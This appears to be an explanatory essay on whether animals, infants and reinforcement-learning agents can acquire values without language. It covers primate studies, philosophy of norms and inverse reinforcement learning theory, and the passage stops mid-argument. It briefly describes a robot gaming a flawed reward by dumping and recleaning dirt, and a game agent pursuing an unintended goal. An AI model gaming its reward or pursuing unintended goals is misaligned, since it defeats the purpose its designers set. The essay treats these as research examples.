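# Passing on values without language: animals, infants and reinforcement-learning agents

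## What it means to pass on a value without language

People pass on much of what they value by talking, as when they explain, praise, scold or tell stories. Animals, infants too young to speak and many machines also learn from others, and researchers in several fields have asked whether they can take up values without words. De Waal and Johanowicz (1993, *Modification of Reconciliation Behavior Through Social Experience*) housed young rhesus monkeys for five months with stumptail macaques, a related species that makes peace more readily after a fight. The share of fights after which the rhesus monkeys had a friendly reunion tripled, and it stayed high after the stumptails had gone.

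De Waal and Johanowicz suggested that contact with a more relaxed species had changed the monkeys' social attitude. A sceptic could answer that the monkeys had only learned a routine, or had learned that reunions restore calm. We need some definitions to choose between these explanations.

### Habits, preferences, values and norms

Suppose a young ape leaves part of its fruit for a companion. This may be a habit, an action that a familiar setting triggers regardless of the result. An ape with only the habit would keep leaving fruit in the usual spot after the companion had moved away. Or the ape may have a preference for company, and choose to eat with others when it could eat alone. Such a preference can be narrow, and may not predict what the ape would do in other situations.

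A value is a lasting disposition to treat some outcomes as better than others, and it guides choice in more than one situation. An ape that valued its companion being fed would leave fruit for it, but would also step aside at a crowded feeding hole or open a stuck door to a food store, even if nobody had shown it how. The ape need not put the value into words or reflect on it. The value also need not be good, since a group could pass on cruelty as well as kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) distinguishes the values a group lives by from the values that are correct.

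A norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow, and that others' approval or disapproval helps to sustain. If the apes groom those who share fruit and drive off those who do not, sharing is a norm among them. In *Human and nonhuman norms*, Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024) define this behaviour in much the same way, as "socially maintained patterns of behavioural conformity within a community". They give the counterexample of a crowd drinking a lot of water on a hot day, which everyone does because of the heat. Some philosophers set further requirements for a norm, such as punishment by bystanders or a grasp of what one ought to do.

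An ape can follow the norm without holding the value if it shares only because of what happens to apes that don't. Psychologists make a related distinction between informational and normative conformity. In informational conformity, a learner copies others because their behaviour is evidence of what works. For example, a newcomer eats the red berries because everybody else eats them and nobody is ill. In normative conformity, a learner copies others to be accepted or to avoid disapproval. The review *Majority rules* links informational conformity to forming accurate beliefs and normative conformity to being accepted by a group, and infers that different mental mechanisms probably serve them.

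One way to test for normative conformity, which is conforming to gain acceptance, is to compare what individuals do in private with what they do in front of the group. People who conform for this reason side with the majority less often when alone. *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* (2015) reported no good evidence of normative conformity in animals and no known attempt to make this comparison in nonhuman primates. There is better evidence that an audience matters to some animals. Andrews and colleagues note that cleaner fish, which eat parasites off other fish, cheat more when their partner cannot see them. But sensitivity to being watched need not involve following a majority.

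### Copying, finding out and coming to care

Social learning is learning influenced by observing or interacting with others, a definition similar to the one in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Transmission of a value is narrower, and much social learning does not involve it. It happens when a learner comes to hold a value because of what others do or how they respond, and not because of the learner's genes or physical surroundings alone.

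A learner may simply copy an action. Copying takes little effort because the learner does not have to work out why others act as they do, but Uchiyama, Tennie and Wu (2023), in *Model-Based Assimilation Transmits and Recombines World Models*, point out that copied actions adapt poorly when the learner's skills, preferences or goals differ from those of the individual being copied. An experiment with people supports this trade-off. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025), groups of participants passed on what they had learned to later groups. When the environment was stable, they more often handed down fixed procedures. When it kept changing, they more often told their successors which outcomes were valuable and what caused what.

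A learner may also find out what others value. Uchiyama and colleagues give the example of a woman who goes to the supermarket across town. An onlooker can infer that she values it more than the nearer one, and can also try to work out what she believes the shop stocks and what she likes to eat. Wu, Vélez and Cushman (2022), in *Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning*, treat copying, inferring values, and inferring beliefs and rewards as separate strategies, and argue that people switch between them depending on how much effort each takes and how flexible its results are.

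None of this makes the onlooker care about the shop. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between knowing what someone wants and wanting it too. A robot that watches a person every morning can learn that the person wants coffee. Its designers want it to know about this desire and act on the person's behalf, not to want coffee itself.

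Emulation, which means pursuing the same goal as a model by one's own means, can look like adopting the model's value but often isn't. An ape that sees another ape extract a nut and then goes after nuts in its own way probably liked nuts already. A learner can also adopt a value without emulating anyone. For example, a young monkey might come to care about peace in its group without any idea of what its elders want.

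### Learners without language and teachers without language

In the macaque experiment, neither the learners nor their tutors had language. A prelinguistic human infant does not yet produce language either, but it has heard speech or seen sign, and the adults who smile and frown at it formed their values partly in conversation.

The difference is even clearer in machines, because a robot may have no language while the engineer who builds it does. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) explains its theory with a simulated robot that has to get past a rug. The robot's possible goals combine three features: keeping off the rug, avoiding dirt and reaching a target. A person can correct the robot's path without speaking, and the robot will adjust how much weight it gives each feature. But someone had already chosen those features, and very likely thought of them in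 words.

Success with such a robot would show that a learner can acquire a value without language, but not whether the value could have arisen and spread among creatures that all lacked language. That second question matters a good deal to a biologist studying how norms began, though it may not matter to an engineer.

### Channels other than words

Whether or not the teacher can speak, a value can reach a learner through several non-verbal channels:

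- Demonstration. The learner watches somebody act. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates demonstrations in which a person enters the right actions directly from those in which a robot only sees a human body move. The watching robot has the harder job, since it must work out which of its own movements correspond.
- Emotional expression. A face, a cry or a posture shows that somebody likes or dislikes what is happening. Household dogs, for instance, respond to an owner's anger.
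- Sanctions. A sanction is a response by others that rewards or punishes behaviour, such as grooming, exclusion or attack. Female vervet monkeys selectively groom males that take part in fights with other groups, according to Andrews and colleagues.
- Physical correction. The teacher changes the learner's movement by hand, as when a person pushes a robot into the correct position, an example in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025). Correction of any sort seems rare in animals. Andrews and colleagues know only of anecdotes, among them a chimpanzee mother who slowly showed her daughter how to hold a nut-cracking hammer.
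- Choice of surroundings. Others decide what the learner meets and whom it may approach. Adult chimpanzees let infants stay close in situations where they would not put up with juveniles. Jeon and colleagues add the traces that people leave behind: shoes in a neat row by the door tell a robot that someone cares about order.

The last item counts as transmission only because somebody arranged the surroundings. If every animal in a valley learns from a drought to guard its food, nobody has passed anything on to them.

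What a learner can infer from a signal depends on what else the other party could have done. Jeon and colleagues apply this to a robot's off switch. The person who switched the robot off could have left it running, so a robot that considers this alternative can infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do, and apply that lesson in later situations. If it is wrong about the alternatives, it will learn the wrong lesson.

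### Some terms from machine learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that bring more reward. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. The reward function gives each situation or action a number, with higher numbers for those that count as better. In most RL work a person writes the reward function, and small mistakes in it can have serious consequences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again.

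RL researchers also use "value" to mean the total reward that an agent can expect from a situation or an action. Value in this sense is a forecast, and an agent may improve its forecasts by watching others without any change in what counts as reward for it.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from a person's behaviour the reward function that the person seems to be pursuing. It usually assumes that the person acts efficiently, or nearly so. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so the method needs another rule for choosing among them. Efficient behaviour can also be poor teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that someone who makes coffee briskly never shows the robot where the spare supplies are or what to do when the pot has stood too long on the hotplate.

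Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, an agent learned to play a video game in which it earned reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced this problem.

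Changing the training objective can help as well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared the standard objective, high average reward, with methods designed to reduce the agent's worst shortfall from the best possible result. Those methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy they were designed to find.

### Three tests

The coin agent behaved as its trainers wanted during training but had learned something they didn't intend. A monkey or an infant could do the same, so good behaviour in front of the teacher is weak evidence that a value has been passed on. Three tests make the evidence stronger: whether the difference in behaviour comes from exposure to others, whether it carries over to new situations, and whether it persists when the demonstrator is gone or compliance requires giving something up.

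Learners can change for reasons other than exposure, so its effect has to be tested against a comparison group. Young monkeys grow up, for example, and captive ones get used to their cages. De Waal and Johanowicz therefore put other rhesus monkeys of the same age and sex through the same procedure without the stumptails. Simulations need a comparison group too. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) let simulated agents search a grid for rewards, some alone and some in view of an expert. Even the lone agents' forecasts came to resemble the expert's, since they were exploring the same grid, so only the extra resemblance among agents that had watched the expert counts as social.

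A value, unlike a habit, carries over to new situations, and observing a learner in them helps to reveal which value it has. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of the trials they counted, so colour had mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more to their own maze agents. In both studies, the agents' behaviour in training could not have shown which feature mattered more.

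Persistence matters because a learner may comply only while somebody is there to follow or to fear. Keßler and colleagues removed the expert halfway through. Agents that had followed it without an internal map of the grid then did worse than comparable agents that had always been alone. Followers that had a map kept improving, so what they gained by copying outlasted the expert. Sacrifice matters for a similar reason, since an ape with more fruit than it can eat gives up nothing by sharing. When an animal gives something up to conform and has no audience, Andrews and colleagues take this as a mark of intrinsic motivation, meaning that the animal expects no reward, favour or gain in reputation.

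A learner has to pass all of these tests together, because a habit can also outlast the teacher and an inborn taste can also show up in many new situations. Keßler and colleagues' agents show how much it can add to test whether a learner keeps to a value when doing so means less reward. When the researchers swapped two of the rewards, the agents with an internal map went to the reward's new location. Agents that had adopted the expert's tastes would presumably have kept going to the old places, even for less reward. These agents had learned from the expert where the reward was, and they stopped following that lesson when it no longer led them to the reward.

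### Machines that do not run on language models

Developers can write down principles and train a language model on them. They cannot do this with an agent that takes in only images and outputs only movements, such as many robots and game-playing systems. The goals such an agent ends up pursuing depend on its reward function, the situations it trains in, and whatever it can pick up from people or other agents.

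Brown and Young's experiment suggests that the result can be orderly and hard to undo. Their agents saw mazes as small colour pictures and earned reward for reaching one kind of object. Some then went through a second stage of training on another kind. The researchers then gave the agents pairs of objects that training had never set against each other. In about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for checking, a single score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change what an agent ended up preferring. These are toy mazes, and the agents had no one to learn from, so the experiment is not evidence of transmission. It does show that a machine without language can have something close to a value in the sense defined above, and that later training may not remove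 it.

For robots, the choice between copying a person's behaviour, learning what the person values and adopting those values is a practical one. A robot that copies may fail when conditions change, and one that adopts its owner's desire for coffee will want coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prefer a robot that learns what the person values and has the fixed aim of serving those values. In their scheme, the robot can learn the values by watching the person, but its designers build in the aim.

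## The philosophical dispute over whether norms require language

Suppose that adults in a group of chimpanzees attack any individual that hurts an infant, even when the infant is not their own. A young male growing up in the group learns to be gentle with infants. Philosophers disagree about whether he has learned a norm, and more footage of the group might not settle the question, because they also disagree about what must happen in his mind for this to count as learning one. Some require abilities that only language users clearly have.

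According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant view for most of the subject's history was that only humans have social norms. Its 2026 entry sets out seven models of how a mind might handle norms, and the models differ widely in how much thought they require.

### Fitting a rule and following it

A toddler who pushes a pawn one square forward has made a legal chess move, but she isn't playing chess. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children’s Acquisition and Application of Norms*, use a toddler with a pawn to separate behaviour that merely agrees with a norm from behaviour that happens because of it. Wittgenstein drew this distinction, and the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom built theories of language around it. Applied to animals, their views suggest the following argument:

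1. An action can fit a rule by accident or out of habit.
2. To follow the rule, one must act as one does because the rule requires it.
3. That takes some grasp of the rule, and so of ideas such as "correct" and "mistaken".
4. A creature acquires those ideas by joining a practice of giving and asking for reasons, which requires language.
5. Therefore a creature without language can fit a rule but cannot follow one.

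Neither Sellars nor Brandom thought that people must state a rule to follow it. Stating a rule requires words, which have rules of their own, so someone who had to state every rule before following it could never start. Sellars therefore described an in-between case, in which a child's early speech conforms to the rules because adults who know them have trained the child. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom even imagined a community without language that beats anyone who breaks a norm. But he did not think that punishment alone could explain norms, because a habit of beating people may be just another regularity, and a beating can itself be a mistake.

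The same difficulty arises with real apes. Some female chimpanzees switch to the local way of cracking nuts when they join a new group. Fitzpatrick reports in *Chimpanzee normativity* that the sceptics Schlingloff and Moore see no reason to think these females are aware of any rule. Fitzpatrick thinks chimpanzees probably do have norms, but he calls this the most significant empirical problem for his side. A bystander that barks at an adult for attacking an infant may be objecting to a broken norm or may simply dislike what it sees.

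### Reflection, shared goals and impartial protest

The most demanding account comes from Christine Korsgaard, who works in the tradition of Kant. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To act on a norm is to act on a judgement about what one ought to do.
2. To make that judgement, one must stand back from a desire and ask whether to act on it.
3. Only humans can stand back in this way.
4. Therefore no other animal acts on norms.

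Monkeys and dolphins seem able to monitor how uncertain they are, but that is much less than examining one's motives. Critics reply that young children and many adults would fail Korsgaard's test too. They also suspect that she confuses the question of why moral obligations bind us with the question of what it takes to have moral attitudes. Reflection could explain why obligations bind us, as Kantians hold, even if a creature could have moral attitudes without reflecting on them.

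The psychologist Michael Tomasello puts the weight on cooperation. He argues that norms depend on shared intentionality, the ability to pursue a goal with somebody while each knows that the other shares it. Two friends out for a walk have such a goal, and two strangers who happen to walk side by side do not. In Tomasello's account, early humans reached a point where they could get enough food only by working together. They began to see a task as a set of roles, such as chaser and ambusher, and to resent partners who let them down. Later they extended this sense of "we" from a pair to a whole group. His case against norms in chimpanzees can be put like this:

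1. A social norm concerns what "we" do, whoever happens to be acting.
2. Only a creature capable of shared intentionality can think in terms of "we".
3. Chimpanzees use one another as means to their own ends and do not form shared goals.
4. Therefore chimpanzees have no social norms.

Some field researchers reject Tomasello's claim about chimpanzees, citing group hunts in which individuals seem to take different roles. Even if he is right, his argument does not show that norms need language, because he dates the first skills of shared intentionality to around a child's first birthday, when most children have hardly begun to talk.

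Schmidt and Rakoczy start from what a norm is. In their view it sets a standard of correctness, gives people a reason to act, applies to everyone in the relevant situation, and holds only in certain contexts. Players may use their hands in handball but not in football. They then argue:

1. A norm applies to everyone in the relevant situation, whereas a preference is only one's own.
2. The clearest sign of grasping a norm is therefore to object when somebody breaks it without affecting oneself.
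3. Children do this by the age of two or three, while the behaviour of apes and infants has other explanations, such as self-interest or surprise.
4. Therefore there is no compelling evidence that apes or infants understand norms.

This conclusion rests on the current evidence, and a new experiment could change it. Schmidt and Rakoczy point out that a child who does not object may only be shy, and an ape may have its own reasons for staying out of a quarrel. They also write that one can compare an action with a standard "in propositional or nonpropositional terms", which leaves room for norms that their followers could not put into words.

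### Norms that nobody has put into words

*Naïve Normativity* (Andrews, 2020) begins with the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential definition, on which people follow a social norm because they believe that others follow it and that others think everyone ought to. Few animals are likely to have beliefs about what others believe, but Andrews argues that people often follow norms without such beliefs. Most of us, for example, keep a certain distance from a stranger in conversation, and may notice the rule only when we meet someone from a place with a different one.

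She also retells the story of a Mapuche man who mixed wood ash into his corn. The ash releases niacin, which prevents pellagra, a fatal disease, but he knew only that adding it was the custom. His case shows that one can follow a norm without knowing its point, but not that one can do so without language, since he could at least say that it was the custom. The unnoticed rule about distance is a better example, though the people who follow it can also talk.

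Andrews therefore proposes a less demanding category, animal social norms. Such a norm exists when members of a community show a pattern of behaviour, choose to conform to it, and expect others to conform and to sanction those who don't. This requires four abilities: recognising agents, telling one's own group from outsiders, learning the group's traditions, and responding to behaviour as appropriate or inappropriate. The last is the hardest to establish, because if the response is only a bad feeling about odd behaviour, a sceptic can call it surprise.

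One of three objections Fitzpatrick answers to the claim that chimpanzees have norms is that they are not aware of any rules. He replies that people absorb many norms unconsciously and cannot state them. For him, the test is whether a mental representation of the rule, conscious or not, causes the behaviour. This clearly distinguishes following a rule from behaving in a way that happens to fit it, but nobody yet has a good way to detect such a representation in an ape.

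Another objection, from Tomasello, is that norms require a sense of "we". Fitzpatrick thinks a group can share a rule simply because each member has internalized it, even if none of them knows that the others have too.

The remaining objection is that chimpanzees rarely punish on behalf of others. Fitzpatrick replies that experiments have looked for immediate punishment of food thieves, whereas a chimpanzee might shun an offender over weeks. Punishment may also be rare because most individuals obey. The Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, rarely punish on others' behalf but still have norms about incest and infidelity. A punisher also doesn't have to be impartial, since powerful people often enforce norms that suit them.

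Fitzpatrick also speculates about how a norm could start and spread without words. In this scenario, a high-ranking chimpanzee hates to see infants hurt and attacks those who hurt them. At first, only this chimpanzee reacts that way. But chimpanzees tend to copy those of high rank, and some begin to share the anger and join the attacks. As their number grows, others copy the majority, and every young chimpanzee has to learn not to hurt infants or be punished.

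The story has two gaps. The evidence that chimpanzees pick up lasting emotional dispositions from one another is only suggestive. The copied rule must also become a rule about what chimpanzees ought to do, and Fitzpatrick admits that he cannot fully explain where a concept like "ought" comes from. A follower of Sellars or Brandom would say that it comes from language.

The philosopher Laura Danón argues that Korsgaard's standard is too high, and defends a more modest kind of "ought" in papers from 2019 and 2026, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. She argues that an animal may fall somewhere between a fully reflective agent and a creature controlled by its desires. A chimpanzee choosing among sticks to fish for termites seems to understand what a good tool should be like. This would be an ought-thought, a thought about how things should be, without any reflection on motives.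 But the chimpanzee might instead be predicting which stick will work, and even having a standard for sticks would not show that it has one for how to treat infants.

Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, in *In search of animal normativity*, prefer to postpone questions about psychology. Researchers disagree so much about how human minds handle norms that they cannot agree on what to look for in animals. The study of animal culture stalled in a similar way in the 1990s, when sceptics insisted that real culture required teaching and imitation. It made progress after biologists began looking for socially learned traditions first and asking about the mechanisms afterwards.

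Westra and colleagues suggest studying norms by first finding a pattern of conformity, then checking whether others' responses help maintain it. Those responses need not be deliberate. If animals avoid a companion because its odd behavior startles them, they give it a reason to conform.

This approach makes the category very broad. Mormon crickets march in swarms and eat those that fall out of step, so their marching would seem to qualify as a norm, and Westra and colleagues accept this. But a cricket learns nothing from its neighbours by being eaten. A norm in this broad sense can exist even if no individual has acquired it from others, so finding one does not show that anything has been transmitted.

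### Acting for moral reasons without examining them

Mark Rowlands argues that an animal can act for moral reasons even if it cannot think about them. He calls such an animal a moral subject, and distinguishes it from a moral agent, who is also responsible for what it does. For example, a rat might free a companion from water because the companion's distress upsets it. The rat cannot ask itself whether this feeling is a good guide. According to Rowlands, the feeling still responds reliably to something bad, another's distress, so the badness of the companion's situation can be the rat's reason for helping.

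The traditional view is that an animal unable to examine its motives has no control over them. On this view, it makes no sense to say that the animal should resist or embrace a motive, so the motive cannot give it a moral reason. Rowlands replies that the ability to examine motives does not explain control over them, because a creature controlled by its desires might equally be controlled by its thoughts about those desires.

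A simpler objection is that the rat may only want to stop feeling upset. Rowlands' account also depends on an ethical theory, because the rat's feeling counts as moral only if distress really is bad. Other critics think he gives animals too little credit. On one view of responsibility, people deserve praise or blame for the good or ill will they show, whether or not they reflect on it. An elephant that helps an ailing companion out of concern would then deserve some praise, and it would be hard to distinguish moral subjects from moral agents.

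If Rowlands is right, a creature without language can have something like a value. But concern for a companion is different from sensitivity to a rule, so the rat need not have a norm. It also need not have learned its concern from anyone. Many animals automatically become distressed when others are distressed, and where this response is inborn, nobody has passed on a value.

### How much Heyes leaves to language

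Fitzpatrick draws on theories that give humans a specialised mental system for norms. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) doubts that we inherit such a system. She divides normative behaviour into compliance, enforcement and commentary (saying what people should or shouldn't do). Compliance and enforcement begin with ordinary learning processes that many animals share.

Her example of compliance is a Victorian child who learns to stand when an adult enters the room. At first the child stands because adults respond with smiles and attention, but after many repetitions, standing becomes enjoyable in itself. Enforcement can be even simpler. People tend to find familiar behaviour pleasant and unexpected behaviour unpleasant, so they are friendlier to those who do the usual thing, perhaps without intending to teach them anything.

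All of this can happen without a rule in the child's mind, so Heyes and Fitzpatrick give different answers about the child. Heyes holds that the child complies with a norm because its behaviour matches what others approve, while Fitzpatrick holds that it follows the norm only if a mental representation of the rule is among the causes of its behaviour.

Heyes gives language a large role in what comes next. Children gradually realise that other people expect things of them. They learn most explicit rules, and distinctive ways of reasoning with them, through conversation and other forms of cultural learning. Commentary also lets adults negotiate what the norms should be. Heyes cites evidence that the moral reasoning of 10- to 15-year-olds develops further when parents and friends draw out their opinions. However, the researchers measured this development by what the children said about moral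 dilemmas. Conversation would be expected to help people talk about norms, so the result is weak evidence about whether the children could have had the norms without it.

Heyes also questions how sharply people separate what is common from what is right. In 30 European countries, adults who thought a questionable behaviour was more common tended to find it more justifiable. Schmidt and Rakoczy describe a similar tendency in children as an eagerness to find norms everywhere. People who have language do not always distinguish regularities from norms, so it would be odd to require apes to do so perfectly.

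### Having a norm and being able to discuss it

Only the argument from Sellars and Brandom makes language a requirement for norms. To reach that conclusion, Korsgaard's argument would need an extra premise, that nobody can examine their motives without language. Even then, it would be more convincing as an account of how people justify norms than of how they come to have them. Tomasello's argument concerns a skill that he finds in children who barely speak, and Schmidt and Rakoczy's concerns what researchers can detect.

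That argument depends on whether a creature can treat an action as mistaken without taking part in an exchange of reasons. Andrews and Danón think it can, but their examples also fit an animal that is surprised, displeased or good at predicting what works. No one has proven that having a norm requires language, or that apes have norms in any demanding sense.

The case that language is necessary is much stronger for criticising and changing norms. *Humans, the Norm-Breakers* (Andrews, 2023) responds to a book by Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, who identify norms with the capacity for language and suggest that norms helped early humans cope with rapid change. Andrews replies that norms are conservative. They make other people predictable, but they can hinder people when circumstances are new. For example, the first person to put meat in a fire may have broken a norm about how to treat precious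 food.

Andrews argues that the combination of norms and language helped our ancestors to change. A group that can talk about a norm can debate it, propose another, or accept somebody's excuse for breaking it. She sees no evidence so far that other animals have norms about norms, such as a norm about which excuses to accept. Some human societies do not seem to accept excuses either, so accepting them is not essential to having norms.

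Recent work in biology makes a similar division. In *Social interdependencies* (2026), van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart trace both felt obligation and the judging of others to parental care. A parent feels driven to feed its young, and the young may throw a tantrum when the parent stops. Van Schaik and colleagues propose that the same mechanisms later evolved to work in friendships and groups. On their account, language became involved when humans began to negotiate and state their moral prescriptions, which could then vary between cultures.

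A tantrum over food is very different from a norm as Schmidt and Rakoczy understand it, because it concerns only what one individual wants from another. Van Schaik and colleagues themselves call the expectations within a pair "private norms". Their theory also gives inherited hormonal systems a large role, so it may explain why animals are ready to care about each other without showing that they learn whom or what to care about.

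### What would count as passing on a norm

The young male chimpanzee from the beginning would have to acquire different things on different accounts:

| Account | What he must acquire | Could he do so without language? |
|---|---|---|
| Westra and colleagues | Gentleness that others' responses keep up | Yes |
| Heyes | Learned gentleness that matches what others approve or enforce | Yes, though he would lack explicit rules |
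| Fitzpatrick | A mental representation of the rule that causes him to be gentle | Yes, if chimpanzees form such representations |
| Schmidt and Rakoczy | A standard that he applies to everyone | Perhaps, but compelling evidence is lacking |
| Sellars and Brandom | An understanding that hurting infants is incorrect | No |
| Korsgaard | A judgement that he ought to be gentle, made by examining his motives | No, since she thinks only humans can do this |

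These differences affect which experiments would be convincing. Suppose the adults who punish rough behaviour disappear and the male starts biting infants. Westra and colleagues could still say that the group had a norm and that he had learned to conform to it. But he had not acquired a value, because his concern for infants did not outlast the threat of punishment.

Now suppose the chimpanzee stays gentle after the adults have gone. This is better evidence of a value, but it would not satisfy Schmidt and Rakoczy. Heyes' account explains how an action can become enjoyable through repeated reward, without any thought that others ought to do the same. Schmidt and Rakoczy would want to see whether he objects when another chimpanzee hurts an infant he has no stake in. Fitzpatrick would add that even an objection might express only a personal dislike.

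Holding a value requires neither a concept of "ought" nor the ability to defend the value, so the arguments that language is necessary apply mainly to norms. A male animal could care about infants even if his group had no norm about them. A group without language might pass on gentleness for generations, but its members could not discuss whether to make an exception. The norm would change only if some members behaved differently and others followed.

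## What behaviour alone can reveal about the values behind it

A chimpanzee that is gentle with infants may care about them, fear the adults or hope for grooming in return. It cannot explain its motive, so an observer has to infer it from the animal's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) states this as a mathematical problem, and researchers have proved a good deal about what an observer can and cannot learn.

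### The formal problem

An inverse reinforcement learning problem starts with a description of a world, which lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions open to it, and the probability that each action leads to each new situation. It also includes a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's patience. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked which reward functions make a policy optimal, given the policy, the world and the discount factor.

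Any behaviour is consistent with many reward functions. If every situation brings the same reward c, every policy earns c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so every policy is optimal. An observer could therefore explain everything a chimpanzee does by supposing that it doesn't care what happens. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the constant reward, but it is only a rule of thumb, since an animal may have just a slight preference for what it does.

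Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a less obvious ambiguity in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. If each situation s is given a number Φ(s), called its potential, then a form of reward shaping that adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′ leaves the best policy unchanged.

Suppose γ is 0.9, a spot beside a fig tree has a potential of 10, and everywhere else has a potential of 0. An ape that walks to the tree gains 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it leaves on the next step, it loses 10, which counts as 9 because it comes one step later. If it stays for ever, it loses 1 at every step, and these losses, once discounted, also add up to 9. Whatever the ape does, the gains and losses cancel out. In general, they sum to minus the potential of the starting point, which the ape can no longer change. One observer could say the ape loves reaching the tree and dislikes every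 moment after that, another could say the tree means nothing to it, and its behaviour would fit both accounts.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much an agent's behaviour leaves undetermined about its rewards when it chooses with some randomness. In a world with 10 situations and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find, one for each action in each situation. The agent's action probabilities provide only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so 10 numbers remain undetermined however long the observer watches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to much more general worlds, including ones where positions and movements vary continuously.

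Watching an animal learn may not reveal what it values. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with different expectations. If those expectations match the potentials that define the shaping rewards, the two learners make the same adjustments throughout, and their behaviour is indistinguishable under a broad range of policies. An infant ape born expecting good things near its mother might behave exactly like one that enjoys approaching her.

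How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the observer wants to use the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under the usual assumptions about the agent, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the world stays the same. In a new world, however, the inferred reward function may recommend the wrong behaviour. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for values, which are supposed to guide choice in more than one situation.

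### An example with shared food

Suppose an animal that shares food with a companion loses 1, while the companion gains 5 and returns a favour worth 2. An animal that keeps its food scores 0. Sharing scores 1 if the animal gives no weight to the companion's gain, and more if it gives that gain positive weight, so sharing alone doesn't reveal whether the animal values the companion's gain.

| Weight on the companion's gain | Companion repays | Companion does not repay |
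|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (caring) | −1 + 2.5 + 2 = 3.5, so it shares | −1 + 2.5 = 1.5, so it shares |
| 0 (selfish) | −1 + 2 = 1, so it shares | −1, so it keeps the food |

As long as the companion repays, both animals share. Any weight above −0.2 is enough, so even a slightly spiteful animal would share. Once repayment stops, only animals with a weight above 0.2 go on sharing, so the observer can tell that the caring animal gives its companion some weight, but can't tell that the weight is 0.5. The observer could measure it more closely by raising the cost. Without repayment, an animal that shares at a cost of 2 but not 3 must have a weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

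In real cases, it is seldom clear which values explain a behaviour. Male vervet monkeys that adopt the food choices of a group they have just joined may want to be accepted, or they may trust the locals' judgement. People who give away onions in a cooperative video game may be kind or may expect something in return.

The example also assumes that the animal knows when repayment has stopped. A selfish animal that has not noticed, or that shares out of habit, will keep sharing and look as if it cares. To avoid this mistake, an observer needs to know how the animal's values lead to its actions.

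### Values and the planning that serves them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. The paper assumes an observer who knows the policy perfectly and so can predict what the agent will do in every situation.

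Even this observer cannot rule out any reward function, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy.

In the most troubling case, two planners with opposite values behave identically. A perfect planner always picks the action that best serves its reward function, and a perfectly perverse planner always picks the one that serves it worst. With the sign of every reward reversed, the perverse planner does exactly what the perfect planner did with the original rewards. In the sharing example, the perverse counterpart of the caring animal wants its companion to go hungry. It scores sharing at −3.5 with repayment and −1.5 without, and keeping the food at 0. Since it always chooses the lower score, it shares in both cases. No experiment on its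 choices could distinguish it from the caring animal. Natural selection would not remove it either, because an ape that wanted to starve but always chose the action that served that goal worst would eat well.

An ape that reaches for food could be described as wanting food and acting on that want, or as wanting to go without food and always acting against that want. I think the second description fails if a value is a disposition that guides choice, because something the ape unfailingly acts against is hardly a value. But I think the choice of description still matters, since a robot that tried to satisfy the reversed values would take the ape's food away. Ruling out the wholly perverse planner also doesn't help with ordinary mistakes. People and animals sometimes act against their own aims, and an observer has to decide which actions to treat as mistakes.

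### Why a preference for simplicity is not enough

When several theories fit the facts equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. They argue as follows:

1. A program that produces the planner and the reward function can also produce the policy, by applying one to the other. So it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
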